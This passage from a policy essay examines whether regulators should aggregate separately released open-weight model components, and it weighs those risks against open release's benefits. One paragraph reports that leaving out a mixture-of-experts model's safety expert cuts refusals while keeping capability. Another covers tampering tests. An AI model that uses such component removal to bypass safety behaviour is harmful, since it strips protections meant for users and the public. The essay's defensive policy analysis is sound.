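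A further difference is that strangers can do the assembly. Iraq had a plan for its steel tubes, which British officials could have discovered by comparing notes. When a developer publishes an encoder, there may be no plan to discover. Twelve experts alone can form

2¹² − 1 = 4,095

different sets, and a developer cannot test them all. It can test the complete set, which is likely to be among the most capable, and a few others that a malicious user would want.

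The results of Morrison and colleagues suggest testing the set of all experts except the one for safety. With that set, their model scored 74.9 on safety tests, compared with 94.0 for the full set, while its math and code scores barely changed. A user who wanted fewer refusals could leave out the safety expert's file, without any fine-tuning.

Models are much easier to test than missiles. American officials argued for eight years about crates in Pakistan that they could not open, but a developer can join its own components and test the result in days, before anyone else has them. Measuring what the assembled model does also avoids much of the argument about thresholds and linking phrases. Since the FlexOlmo experts looked weak on their own, the developer should test the whole set as well as each part.

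Tests before release can still miss abilities that users add later. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend tampering tests, in which evaluators fine-tune the model to do harm. They also discuss removing dangerous material from the training data. Several studies found that this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, but an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers of separate experts could each filter their own data, though researchers do not yet know how far a model can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless material.

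The United States may also have no official check on a developer's tests. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the government's voluntary review of frontier models exempts American companies' open-weight models. If so, the review leaves out models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

### The case for open release

A broad rule on parts would put at risk the benefits of publishing components separately. With FlexOlmo, hospitals could improve a shared model while keeping their records on their own computers. Kumaresan combined specialists in Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and computer code, and the combined model's perplexity in Yoruba, roughly the number of likely candidates for each next word, fell from 41.9 to 7.7. Projects like these are open to contributors who could never afford a large training run. Open releases also help outside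 researchers, who have used DeepSeek's R1 model to study the safety of a system close to the frontier.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that restrictions can move risk elsewhere. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centers with AI processors, and much of the world therefore relies on models that it can download and adapt. If those models disappear without a supervised replacement, users may turn to suppliers that no regulator monitors. This is a strong objection to restricting ordinary open models, but a weaker one to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because few models that people run on their own hardware come near it.

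An aggregation rule could easily subject these small projects to the control again. Suppose 100,000 people each fine-tune the same open model with 10²¹ operations. The sum is 10²⁶, even though nobody will combine the results. To avoid this, the rule would have to count only components that somebody intends to combine or has designed to work together, which brings back the problem of proving intent.

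Any American license requirement also carries a legal risk. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Those might include short deadlines for officials and quick access to a court, which would suit a rule covering a few large models better than one covering every adapter.

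In 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same approach. Most components add little marginal risk. Another vision encoder adds almost nothing to the many already public, and a projector saves its users only a day or two of work.

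But a developer who assesses components one at a time can misjudge the set. Each of the twelve experts might add little to what is already available, so a reviewer could reasonably approve them all one by one, even though the complete model is much more capable than anything else people can download. The reviewer should consider each new component in combination with everything already published that fits it, and compare that combination with the best model available before the first component came out.
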